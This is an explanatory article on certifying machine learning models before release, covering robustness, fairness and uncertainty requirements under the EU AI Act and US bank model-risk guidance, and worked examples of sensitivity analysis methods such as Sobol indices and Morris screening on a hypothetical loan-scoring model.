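# Certifying machine learning models before release: robustness, fairness, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis

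## What does it mean to certify a model before release?

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes from examples instead of written rules. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs fit a collection of data. The developer then freezes the parameters and puts the model to use, for instance to read scans, filter malware or score loan applications. Certification before release is a statement by a responsible party, based on specified evidence, that the fixed model meets specified requirements. Three requirements matter here. A robust model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. A fair model treats groups and individuals equally, within a limit agreed beforehand. A model with sound uncertainty estimates gives its outputs probabilities or ranges that match what later happens.

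Regulators use "certificate" to mean a statement about the model, usually a signed document, while neural network researchers use it to mean a mathematical or statistical guarantee, for example that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the model's decision. Such a guarantee can support a regulator's statement, but it doesn't establish that the guaranteed property was the right one to require.

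### Testing, verification, audit and certification

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is the usual reference for vocabulary and covers products and services of every kind. It defines testing as determining a characteristic of an object according to a procedure. For example, a tester might add noise to a thousand images and find that a classifier labels 940 of them correctly. That is a test result, but the tester has not yet judged whether 940 is good enough.

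The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guide from the UK government's technology department (DSIT), describes formal verification as the use of mathematics to establish whether a system satisfies a requirement. A proof covers every input in a stated region, not just the inputs that somebody tested, but it takes a lot of computation. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that an exact method for measuring the failure rate of 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance networks took hours, and hit a 24-hour limit on slightly larger problems. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that verification methods were orders of magnitude short of what was needed for the perception models then in use.

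An auditor gathers information, including test results, and evaluates it against requirements. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that tests produce observations, while an audit must judge whether the evidence is adequate for a stated claim and make the limits of that judgment explicit. An audit depends heavily on the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the model and look at its outputs. White-box access adds the parameters and intermediate computations, and what the paper calls outside-the-box access adds code, documentation, data and the developer's internal results. The term "audit" is used loosely, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) notes that some researchers' "audits" cover the whole process of design and deployment. It prefers "assurance" for that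 wider activity.

Certification is a statement issued after someone has reviewed the evidence and made a decision. The ISO/IEC vocabulary reserves the word for statements by an independent third party and calls a developer's statement about its own product a "declaration". Writers on machine learning use the word more loosely. For example, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, uses "certification" without requiring an outside authority. This broader usage does little harm as long as the reader knows who issued the statement.

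### The parts of a certification scheme

A certification scheme is the set of rules that certifiers follow. For a model, the scheme specifies the object certified, the property, the evidence, the threshold and the certifier.

People often mistake what a certificate covers. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organization, and still deploy an unsafe model. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) points out that conformity with the standard does not certify the safety or security of any deployed system, because what is certified is the organization's management. A certificate for a model should name one fixed version of the parameters and any other part of the system that affects the decision, such as the score at which the answer switches from no to yes.

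The property is the requirement stated in a form that somebody can check, so "robust" alone is not enough. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of a claim that an image classifier keeps a specified minimum accuracy when the images contain random noise of a stated severity. Evidence for that claim does not show that the classifier stays accurate under fog or blur. The evidence may include test results, logs, analyses and documentation, and for a learned model it should also cover the data and the training.

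A threshold determines whether a measured result passes, and it should be set before anyone measures. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict chronic kidney disease, defined eight criteria before the analysis began. They included a calibration error of at most 0.10 and coverage of at least 0.90 on patients from a separate source. A pass earned two points, and a miss within 20% of the threshold earned one. Read literally, that rule gives a point for coverage of 0.72, so a scoring rule can make a criterion much less strict than its stated threshold suggests.

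Levy and Perl also propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of input variations the model must handle. The developer then samples inputs from that range, and the model is certified if and only if the statistical upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed δ. They compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, because it requires a judgment about tolerable harm that engineering results cannot supply. That seems right, but a very low δ can require an impractical number of trials. For an emergency-braking system, they use aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours. They plan the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about ln(1/α)/(2t²) trials to estimate a rate to within a margin t with confidence 1 − α. With t at one in a billion and confidence at 99%, that is more than 2 × 10¹⁸ trials. The braking case is a proof of concept,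 and Levy and Perl leave certification of a real deployed system to future work.

The certifier can be the developer, a party with an interest in using the product (which in the ISO/IEC vocabulary includes purchasers and some regulators), or an independent body. Whoever issues the statement can also suspend or withdraw it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents it covered specify no explicit role for an auditor. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification, and more than 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals.

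### Why ordinary software certification does not fit

Aviation has a mature process for certifying software. Under its standard DO-178C, engineers write requirements, derive the code from them and link the two, so that they can trace every line of code to a requirement that justifies it and every requirement to the code that implements it. Reviewers can then easily spot and question any line that has no corresponding requirement.

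Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, use runway detection to explain why this fails. Nobody can describe in text every way a runway may look across weather, light and sensor quirks, so developers collect millions of images and assume that the data will complete the requirement. Training then produces a very long arithmetic expression whose weights no engineer can trace back to a requirement. Unintended behavior is also harder to rule out, because mislabeled images can cause it without leaving a suspicious line of code for a reviewer to find. The certifier has to focus instead on whether the images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

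The weak point in certifying a neural network is the link between requirement and behavior. A detector may find the runway in nearly all test images, but inspecting its weights will not show which future images it will miss. Some accounts attribute the difficulty to randomness instead. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C assumes the same input always produces the same output, and that a neural network trained on data does not satisfy this assumption. That is true of some systems, but a frozen classifier ordinarily returns the same answer for the same image.

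Researchers began working seriously on the problem in the second half of the 2010s. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 papers from January 2015 to September 2020, with an emphasis on transport. It sorts them into six categories: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and direct proposals for certification. Researchers had mostly studied these topics separately, and no certification method for machine learning existed at the time. Fairness is not one of the categories, perhaps because the search terms focused on cars and aircraft.

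### Evidence on data, training and model: the malware detector

Two years later, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) still found no certification scheme for machine learning and proposed one in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*. In conventional certification, an authority specifies a property, a target and a way of collecting evidence, and an accredited laboratory carries out the checks. Their scheme applies this process separately to the training data, the training process and the model in operation, each with its own property, target and evidence.

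One example is a deep learning model that detects malware from a computer's performance measurements. The property to certify is robustness against inference-time attacks, meaning that the detector should keep working when an attacker perturbs those measurements to hide the malware.

For the data, the training set must contain no poisoned samples, which are records that an attacker plants to distort what the model learns. A detection technique flagged none, so the data passed. For the process, the developers must have used two strengthening methods: adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered examples in the training set, and randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to inputs so that small alterations matter less. The training code and the snapshots saved during training showed no sign of either, so the process failed. For the model, the laboratory tests the detector on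 malware samples it has altered and requires a recall (the share of malware that the detector catches) above 0.95. The detector classified every altered sample as harmless, so its recall was 0.

The verdict is that the detector is not robust enough to operate where attackers are present. The model test alone would have been enough to reach this verdict. Anisetti and colleagues defend the other two checks because they help users understand the result, since the missing methods explain the failed test. This is plausible, but they don't report training a second detector with the two methods to confirm it. The process requirement also has a drawback, because it would fail a model made robust by another technique.

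They allow the authority either to award a separate certificate for each factor that passes or to merge the three assessments by rules set in advance. Separate certificates look risky because this detector would earn one for its data, under the heading of robustness against inference-time attacks, while missing every disguised sample. A sensible merging rule would require passing the model test to earn any certificate.

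### A loan-scoring model

Fairness and uncertainty need a different example, so later sections use an imaginary bank's loan model for worked cases. The model takes an applicant's income, existing debts, years in the current job, length of credit history and postcode, and estimates the probability that the applicant will default. The bank approves the loan if that probability is below 10%. The setting is realistic enough, as the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes a scenario in which a bank hires consultants to formally verify a mortgage model before deployment.

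An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model's output wrong. An applicant who is going to default might hide a small debt to lower the score from 10.2% to 9.9%.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or age, on which law or policy forbids unequal treatment. Even when it is left out of a model's inputs, it can still influence the output through other inputs that correlate with it. In another scenario from the UK government, auditors find that a recruitment model favors candidates from a certain area, and home address may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. A disparity is the difference between groups in a chosen measure. If the bank approves 60% of men and 52% of women, the disparity in approval rates is 8 percentage points.

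Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about five in a hundred of the applicants to whom the model gives a 5% chance of default should default. Coverage is how often a predicted set or interval contains the true answer. If the model can return "repay", "default" or both, 90% coverage means that the returned set includes the actual outcome for nine loans in ten. A model could also achieve this by returning both outcomes for nearly every loan.

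A confidence level is the proportion of repeated samples in which a statistical procedure would give a correct claim. If the model failed some check on 1% of applications, a random sample of 299 would contain no failures with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. Finding no failures in such a sample therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much an output or conclusion changes when inputs, parameters or assumptions change. The bank could raise every applicant's income by 1% and count the decisions that change, or work out how many wrong records would be enough to overturn a finding that the model is fair.

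No established scheme certifies robustness, fairness and uncertainty together, although the European Union's AI Act already requires some such checks for high-risk systems. Levy and Perl's certificate explicitly excludes fairness and covers random disturbances, not attacks. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald come closer in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). They took a facial emotion recognition model through a full cycle of self-certification on reliability and fairness, two of the six dimensions in a catalogue from the German research organization Fraunhofer. Their first model fell short partly because its data contained too little information about age and race to assess fairness. The model met the criteria after they changed the data and improved it, but they conclude that such a catalogue cannot replace legal compliance. The combined certification discussed here is a proposal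 that draws on practices different communities developed separately and for different purposes.

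## Who requires such checks today, and what do they ask for?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest of any law to requiring all three kinds of check. Bank supervisors in the United States give advice instead, which explicitly included sensitivity analysis until April 2026. Standards bodies publish test methods that companies follow voluntarily, although some of these standards will have legal weight in Europe.

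### The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, or because one of the Act's annexes lists its use. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives credit assessment and recruitment as examples of high-risk uses, so the imaginary bank's loan model would be high-risk.

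Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it or markets it under its own name. Before the system reaches the market, Article 9 requires the provider to test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so the bank would decide how many wrong decisions by the loan model are too many.

The Act addresses fairness mainly through its requirements on data. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. But the article sets no limit on disparities in the model's output. The bank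 could review its loan records carefully and still produce a model that approves men more often than women, and discrimination law would determine whether that gap is lawful.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The article uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as an application form that arrives with the income field blank. The Act treats robustness to deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data, as part of cybersecurity. It requires providers to take measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate".

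Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), read both terms as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. They compare the provisions with machine learning research and find shortcomings. One difficulty is that the Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without specifying how large an alteration the model must withstand. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods that might settle this.

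The words "uncertainty" and "sensitivity" do not appear in Article 15. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. A bank could choose calibration as one of those metrics, but it could also choose a metric that only measures how well the model ranks applicants by risk. A model can rank applicants well while giving a 5% chance of default to a group that defaults 9% of the time, and a bank that approves everyone below 10% would then take on more risk than it expects.

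### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Article 43 determines who checks compliance with the Act. For most uses on the Act's list, including credit scoring, the provider does this itself through "internal control", comparing its quality management, technical documentation and development process with the Act's requirements. No outside body takes part, so the result is a declaration rather than a certification in the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

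Stricter rules apply to biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards or, where the Commission has issued them, its common specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. For AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, the provider follows the assessment procedure already required by the law for that product. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office will become responsible, with some exceptions, for conformity assessments of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

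The loan model would therefore need no outside reviewer before release. The bank would set the thresholds, run the tests and sign the statement. National authorities can inspect the system afterwards, when it has already been scoring applicants. Self-assessment is a weak arrangement when the law leaves the thresholds to the same company, although it is cheaper and quicker, and a bank knows its own data better than an outsider would.

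### The 2026 amendment

These duties were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Parliament backed the amended text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

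As Orrick explains, a listed system that is on the market before the rules start to apply to it has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. A private bank that released its loan model in November 2027 and did not change it afterwards would not have to do any of the high-risk checks. This gives companies a reason to release a model early and avoid improving it later.

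The amendment also makes fairness testing easier. To measure a disparity between ethnic groups, a bank has to know or estimate its applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process it to find and correct bias, and the amendment extends this permission to other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company has to consider synthetic or less sensitive data first. Orrick stresses that the amendment doesn't require companies to look for bias. Article 10 still requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for it.

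### The European standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow one get a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard could therefore define Article 15's "appropriate level" through a test procedure with a pass mark.

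In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible, to write standards for high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026). The missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

By the time of that update, the Commission had cited one standard, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its entry into force to 14 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which concerns the provider's quality management system. Even full compliance with the standard therefore gives a company no presumption about how its model behaves under attack or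 how it treats women.

Standards for the model itself are at earlier stages. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is a full draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as supporting the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15, and Danish Standards lists 30 July 2026 as the end of the draft's public consultation. Under the draft, a provider first establishes where and how the system will operate, then identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, and decides which risks are relevant. The provider then chooses measures against each threat and tests them. The section on adversarial testing covers how to select relevant attacks, design and run the test, and decide what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. A separate section covers acceptance criteria.

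The draft leaves providers considerable freedom. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another one and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The committee also says that the draft offers no guarantee against all possible attacks, which is realistic because new attacks keep appearing and defenses differ between kinds of model. But two systems could both conform after tests of very different severity, so a buyer would still have to read the documentation.

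The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is at an earlier stage. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft edition for November 2026. The standard is broader than Article 10 because it covers bias from algorithm design choices as well as bias in the data. It includes bias that the provider and the deployer (the organization using the system) do not want "according to their specification". That phrase appears to let the bank and its supplier decide, within the limits of the law, which disparities count as unwanted bias.

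The robustness standard is furthest behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for the project to write it as a separate standard, EN 18229-5. The bias project took two years, from November 2024 to November 2026, to reach a draft. At the same pace, a robustness draft would appear around August 2028, eight months after the duties start for the loan model. The committee may well move faster, particularly if it can reuse earlier work. If it doesn't, the bank will still have to show that it complies with Article 15, without the benefit of a presumption of conformity.

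On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The public has an interest in seeing how the committees set the acceptance criteria for bias and resistance to attack.

### Stability and sensitivity in ISO/IEC 24029

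International standards bodies have been working on robustness for longer. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural network robustness among the published standards. Companies use the series voluntarily. The Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal, so following it does not give them a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

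Part 2 of the series, from 2023, covers formal verification. It distinguishes two properties a good network needs. Stability means the output stays the same when the input changes only through noise, and sensitivity means the output responds when the change carries information.

Suppose the bank's software rounds an applicant's income from €40,004 to €40,000. A stable model returns almost the same probability of default. If the applicant's debts double, the probability should rise, and a model that ignored the change would be useless. A model that gave every applicant an 8% chance of default would be perfectly stable, but the bank would approve everyone. A certificate of stability therefore means little without some evidence that the model also responds to changes that matter.

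Someone has to write down the permitted alterations before the test begins, because which changes count as noise cannot be derived mathematically. An applicant's omission of a €200 debt, for example, could be treated as a small error or as relevant information. Some applicants will also be so close to the 10% cutoff that a tiny change in income reverses the decision, as would happen with any smoothly varying score and a fixed cutoff. A requirement that no small change ever alter a decision would therefore be impossible to meet. The bank could instead require stability for applicants at some distance from the cutoff and send the rest to a loan officer.

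"Sensitivity" in this standard is a property the model should have, while sensitivity analysis is an activity that can reveal a failure of either property. An analyst might find that the score jumps when income changes by a few euros, or that it barely moves when debts double.

A draft third part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods, which draw conclusions from a sample of inputs. These methods can handle networks too large for a proof, but they reveal little about rare inputs that the sample missed and an attacker might search for.

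### American banks: SR 11-7 and its replacement

Bank supervisors asked for sensitivity analysis long before machine learning was common in lending. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later adopted essentially the same text, and the quotations here come from its version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

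Under that guidance, banks "should employ sensitivity analysis" where it suits the model. This means making small changes to inputs and parameters and checking that the outputs stay within an expected range. An unexpectedly large change in the output can indicate an unstable model. The guidance also suggests varying several inputs at once, since this can expose unexpected interactions. For example, the loan model might respond reasonably to a shorter credit history or a new job alone, but produce an absurd score for an applicant who has both.

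The regulators also wanted banks to plan how they would respond to the results. If a model looked unstable, management was to consider changing it, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach. The regulators set no numerical limit on instability.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. The differences are considerable:

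| | 2011 text (FDIC version) | SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Banks should use it in development and validation, and repeat it periodically | No mention |
| Robustness | Developers should show that the model is "robust and stable", including under extreme inputs | No mention |
| Uncertainty | Banks should understand and account for it, for example with ranges or confidence intervals | A warning that use beyond a model's intended purpose adds uncertainty |
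| Fairness | No mention | No mention |
| Before first use | Validation in proportion to risk; no use, or only tightly limited use, while significant deficiencies remain | Validation "generally" comes first, but an urgent business need may justify earlier use with controls |
| Later review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Main audience | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

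SR 26-2 does not list sensitivity analysis among its demands, and any summary that says it does is repeating the old text. The closest the new guidance comes is a remark that testing may include "a comparison of alternative assumptions and methodologies". That is a form of sensitivity analysis in the broad sense, but it does not require anyone to change an applicant's income slightly and see how the score changes.

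The agencies also state that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. They can still act when poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The 2011 text was guidance too, but it described what banks "should" do to meet supervisory expectations.

A shorter text has some advantages. Banks had fifteen years to build their validation departments, and a prescriptive list can lead them to run tests that are uninformative for a particular model. Banks can still use sensitivity analysis under SR 26-2, but a validator who wants time and money for it can no longer cite a recommendation from the supervisor.

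SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It would cover the loan model at a large bank, but not a language model that drafts credit reports or an AI agent that collects documents and takes actions on its own. The agencies say they excluded these technologies because they are new and changing rapidly, and they leave it to each bank's risk management to find suitable controls.

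Neither text covers fairness, because both are about risks to the bank. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Separate law, chiefly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, covers discrimination against borrowers and binds lenders regardless of the model guidance. A validation team and a fair-lending team may therefore examine the same loan model for different purposes.

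### Aviation, medical devices and the White House Accord

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it. It builds on a 2024 concept paper in which EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model remains stable under small changes to its inputs and robust in adverse conditions. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to carry the specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

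In the United States, many medical devices legally require authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale, but the agency's guidance on what to submit is not binding. In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled device software, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report performance both overall and for relevant groups of patients, along with the statistical uncertainty of their results. The draft also covers threats specific to AI, including poisoned data and inputs designed to evade the model. In medical guidance, "sensitivity" usually has a different meaning than in "sensitivity analysis". It is the share of patients with a condition whom the device correctly identifies.

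The newest American commitments apply to companies rather than individual models. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed under the voluntary White House Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before those standards exist.

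## What is sensitivity analysis, and what can it measure in a trained model?

Making small changes to a model's inputs, as the 2011 American guidance recommended, is one form of sensitivity analysis. Analysts also use the term for two other activities, so a validator who reports that a model passed a sensitivity analysis should say which kind.

Local sensitivity is how fast the output changes around one particular case, such as one applicant's file. Global sensitivity is how much of the output's variation over the whole range of inputs is due to each input variable. An analyst can also study how sensitive a conclusion is by working out how wrong an assumption behind a test could be before the result changed. The smallest departure from the assumption that would overturn the result is the breakdown value.

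### Local sensitivity

A model's gradient is the list of its slopes at a chosen point, one for each input. Software can compute all of a neural network's slopes together, using as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

Suppose a risk score f depends on an applicant's debts, a, and on how short the credit history is, b, both rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

f = 2a + b + 3ab

The slope is 2 + 3b in the direction of a and 1 + 3a in the direction of b. At the origin, which represents an applicant in the middle of both ranges, the gradient is (2, 1). Debts look twice as influential as credit history there, and the interaction term 3ab has no effect on either slope. For an applicant with the largest debts and the shortest history, the gradient is (5, 4). For an applicant with the longest history, the slope for debts is −1, so more debt lowers the risk score. A validator ought to question that,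 but couldn't detect it from the gradient at the origin.

Gradients are even less informative for a model built from decision trees. Its output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, even if small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output. The analyst has to change the inputs by realistic amounts instead and measure how the output changes.

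Larger steps still leave most of the input space unexplored if the analyst changes one input at a time from a single starting point. With five inputs, as in the loan model, the region enclosed by the tested points fills less than 1% of the space. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, report that most sensitivity studies nevertheless change one input at a time. They attribute this to a lack of skills and resources, and to the "destructive honesty" of global methods, which can uncover so much uncertainty that a model looks useless for policy.

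### Variance shares: the Sobol indices

A global analysis begins with a probability distribution for each input. The analyst draws many inputs from these distributions, runs the model on them and measures the variance of the output, which is its average squared distance from the mean. If the inputs are independent, this variance splits in exactly one way into parts due to single inputs, pairs, triples and so on:

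V(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d

Here Y is the output, d is the number of inputs, and Vᵢ is the variance of E[Y | Xᵢ], the average output when input Xᵢ is fixed and the others vary. Vᵢⱼ is the variance Xᵢ and Xⱼ together contribute beyond their separate effects.

A Sobol index is one of these parts divided by the total variance. The first-order index, Sᵢ = Vᵢ/V(Y), is the share of the variance due to Xᵢ alone. The total index, Tᵢ, adds every interaction that includes Xᵢ. It equals the average variance of Y that remains when all the other inputs are known, divided by V(Y).

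For the risk score f = 2a + b + 3ab, let a and b be independent and uniform on [−1, 1], so that each has variance 1/3. Averaging f over b leaves 2a, with variance 4/3. Averaging over a leaves b, with variance 1/3. The interaction 3ab has variance 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, so the total variance is 8/3. The first-order indices are therefore 0.5 for a and 0.125 for b, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.375. The total indices are 0.875 for a and 0.5 for b, which add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

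Credit history is involved in half of the score's variance, but an analyst who relied on the gradient at the origin would treat the score as 2a + b and attribute 80% of the variance to debts and only 20% to credit history.

These shares depend on the distributions chosen for the inputs as well as on the model. If a varied only between −0.1 and 0.1, the first-order index of b would rise from 0.125 to about 0.93, even with the same scoring formula. A certificate that includes Sobol indices should therefore state the input ranges. The shares also describe how scores differ between applicants, not how uncertain the model is about any one applicant.

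### Estimating the indices

For more complicated models, nobody can calculate the variances by hand, and a full decomposition for d inputs has 2ᵈ − 1 terms, or 1,023 for ten inputs. Analysts usually estimate only the first-order and total indices by running the model on random inputs (Monte Carlo sampling).

The standard procedure starts with two independent random tables of inputs, A and B, each with N rows. For each input i, the analyst makes a copy of A in which column i comes from B. Comparing a row of A with the same row of the copy shows what happens when only input i changes. One estimator of the total index, due to Jansen, averages the squared differences:

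Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A) − f(A with column i from B)]² / V(Y)

Suppose a row of A is (0.5, 0.2) and the value of a in the same row of B is −0.5. Replacing 0.5 with −0.5 changes the score from 1.5 to −1.1, so half the squared difference is 3.38. The average over many rows is 7/3, and dividing it by the variance of the score, 8/3, gives a total index of 0.875. The first-order index for input i comes from a similar comparison between the modified row and the row of B, which share only the value of input i.

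The procedure needs N runs for each of A and B and another N for each of the d inputs, so N(d + 2) in total. With N = 1,000, the loan model's five inputs require 7,000 runs. Most trained models can do this quickly. The procedure becomes slow when each run requires retraining the model, for example to see how the result depends on training settings, or when there are very many inputs. A grayscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs and would need about 50 million runs.

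One way to save runs is to fit an emulator, a fast approximation of the model, and analyze that instead. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tried this on a ten-input model of stress in a material under load. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave sensitivity indices that matched those from two million runs of the model itself. One input accounted for about 70% of the variance. A direct method was unreliable with 1,000 runs and needed tens of thousands to outperform the emulator.

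The bank could also estimate these indices from existing results. For the first-order index of income, it could sort past applicants into income bands, measure the variance of the scores within each band and take the average. Dividing that average by the total variance and subtracting the result from 1 approximates the index. The bank can use the same N applicants for every input. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, extend this approach to neural network problems with more than 10,000 inputs by processing the samples in batches. They warn that bands with equal numbers of samples can bias the estimates even when the sample is large. When most inputs hardly matter, noise can also make the estimated indices add up to far more than 1, so they propose a rule for discarding indices that are indistinguishable from zero. *Global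 Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) presents a related method that uses ranks to estimate every first-order index from one sample. Total indices are harder to estimate this way. Portone and colleagues found that existing methods need far more samples for them, so a bank that relied on old data alone might miss interactions.

### Morris screening

The Morris method is a first pass that uses relatively few model runs to identify the inputs worth studying in detail. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes one input by a fixed step Δ, then changes the next, and continues until every input has moved once. Each change yields an elementary effect, the change in output divided by Δ. The analyst repeats this from R starting points, which takes R(d + 1) runs for a model with d inputs.

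*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) describes a method that summarizes each input by two numbers, the mean absolute elementary effect and the standard deviation of the effects. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative effects from canceling. If the mean is near zero, the input is negligible. A large mean with a small standard deviation indicates a roughly linear effect. A large standard deviation means the effect varies across the input space. Either the effect is nonlinear or the input interacts with others, and the method can't distinguish the two.

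Ten starting points would take 60 runs for the loan model, compared with 7,000 for the Sobol indices. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) gives a similar ratio for a model with 12 inputs, where a variance-based analysis needs at least 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as Morris screening. In Francom and Nachtsheim's example, 44 runs identified the same three leading inputs as the full analysis.

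Averaged gradients can also give an upper bound on a total index, as *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) explains. For an input spread uniformly over an interval of width L, the total index is at most L²ν/(π²V), where ν is the average squared slope and V is the variance of the output. The risk score shows how the measures compare:

| Measure | Debts (a) | Short credit history (b) |
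|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the origin | 2 | 1 |
| Morris: mean absolute effect | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| Morris: standard deviation | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Upper bound on total index | 1.06 | 0.61 |

The large standard deviations indicate that the gradient at the origin is misleading. The bound for a is useless because it exceeds 1, the maximum for any total index. Francom and Nachtsheim likewise got a bound of 1.6 for their most important input. Such bounds are more useful for ruling inputs out. With 200 runs, Francom and Nachtsheim's bounds correctly showed that two of the ten inputs contributed nothing.

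### Correlated inputs

The decomposition assumes that inputs are independent, but in data about people they rarely are. Income, debts, job tenure and postcode tend to vary together. Swapping columns between two tables ignores these links, so it can create an applicant with an income of €9,000 and debts of €500,000. The training data may include no one similar, yet the model's score for this applicant counts as much as any other.

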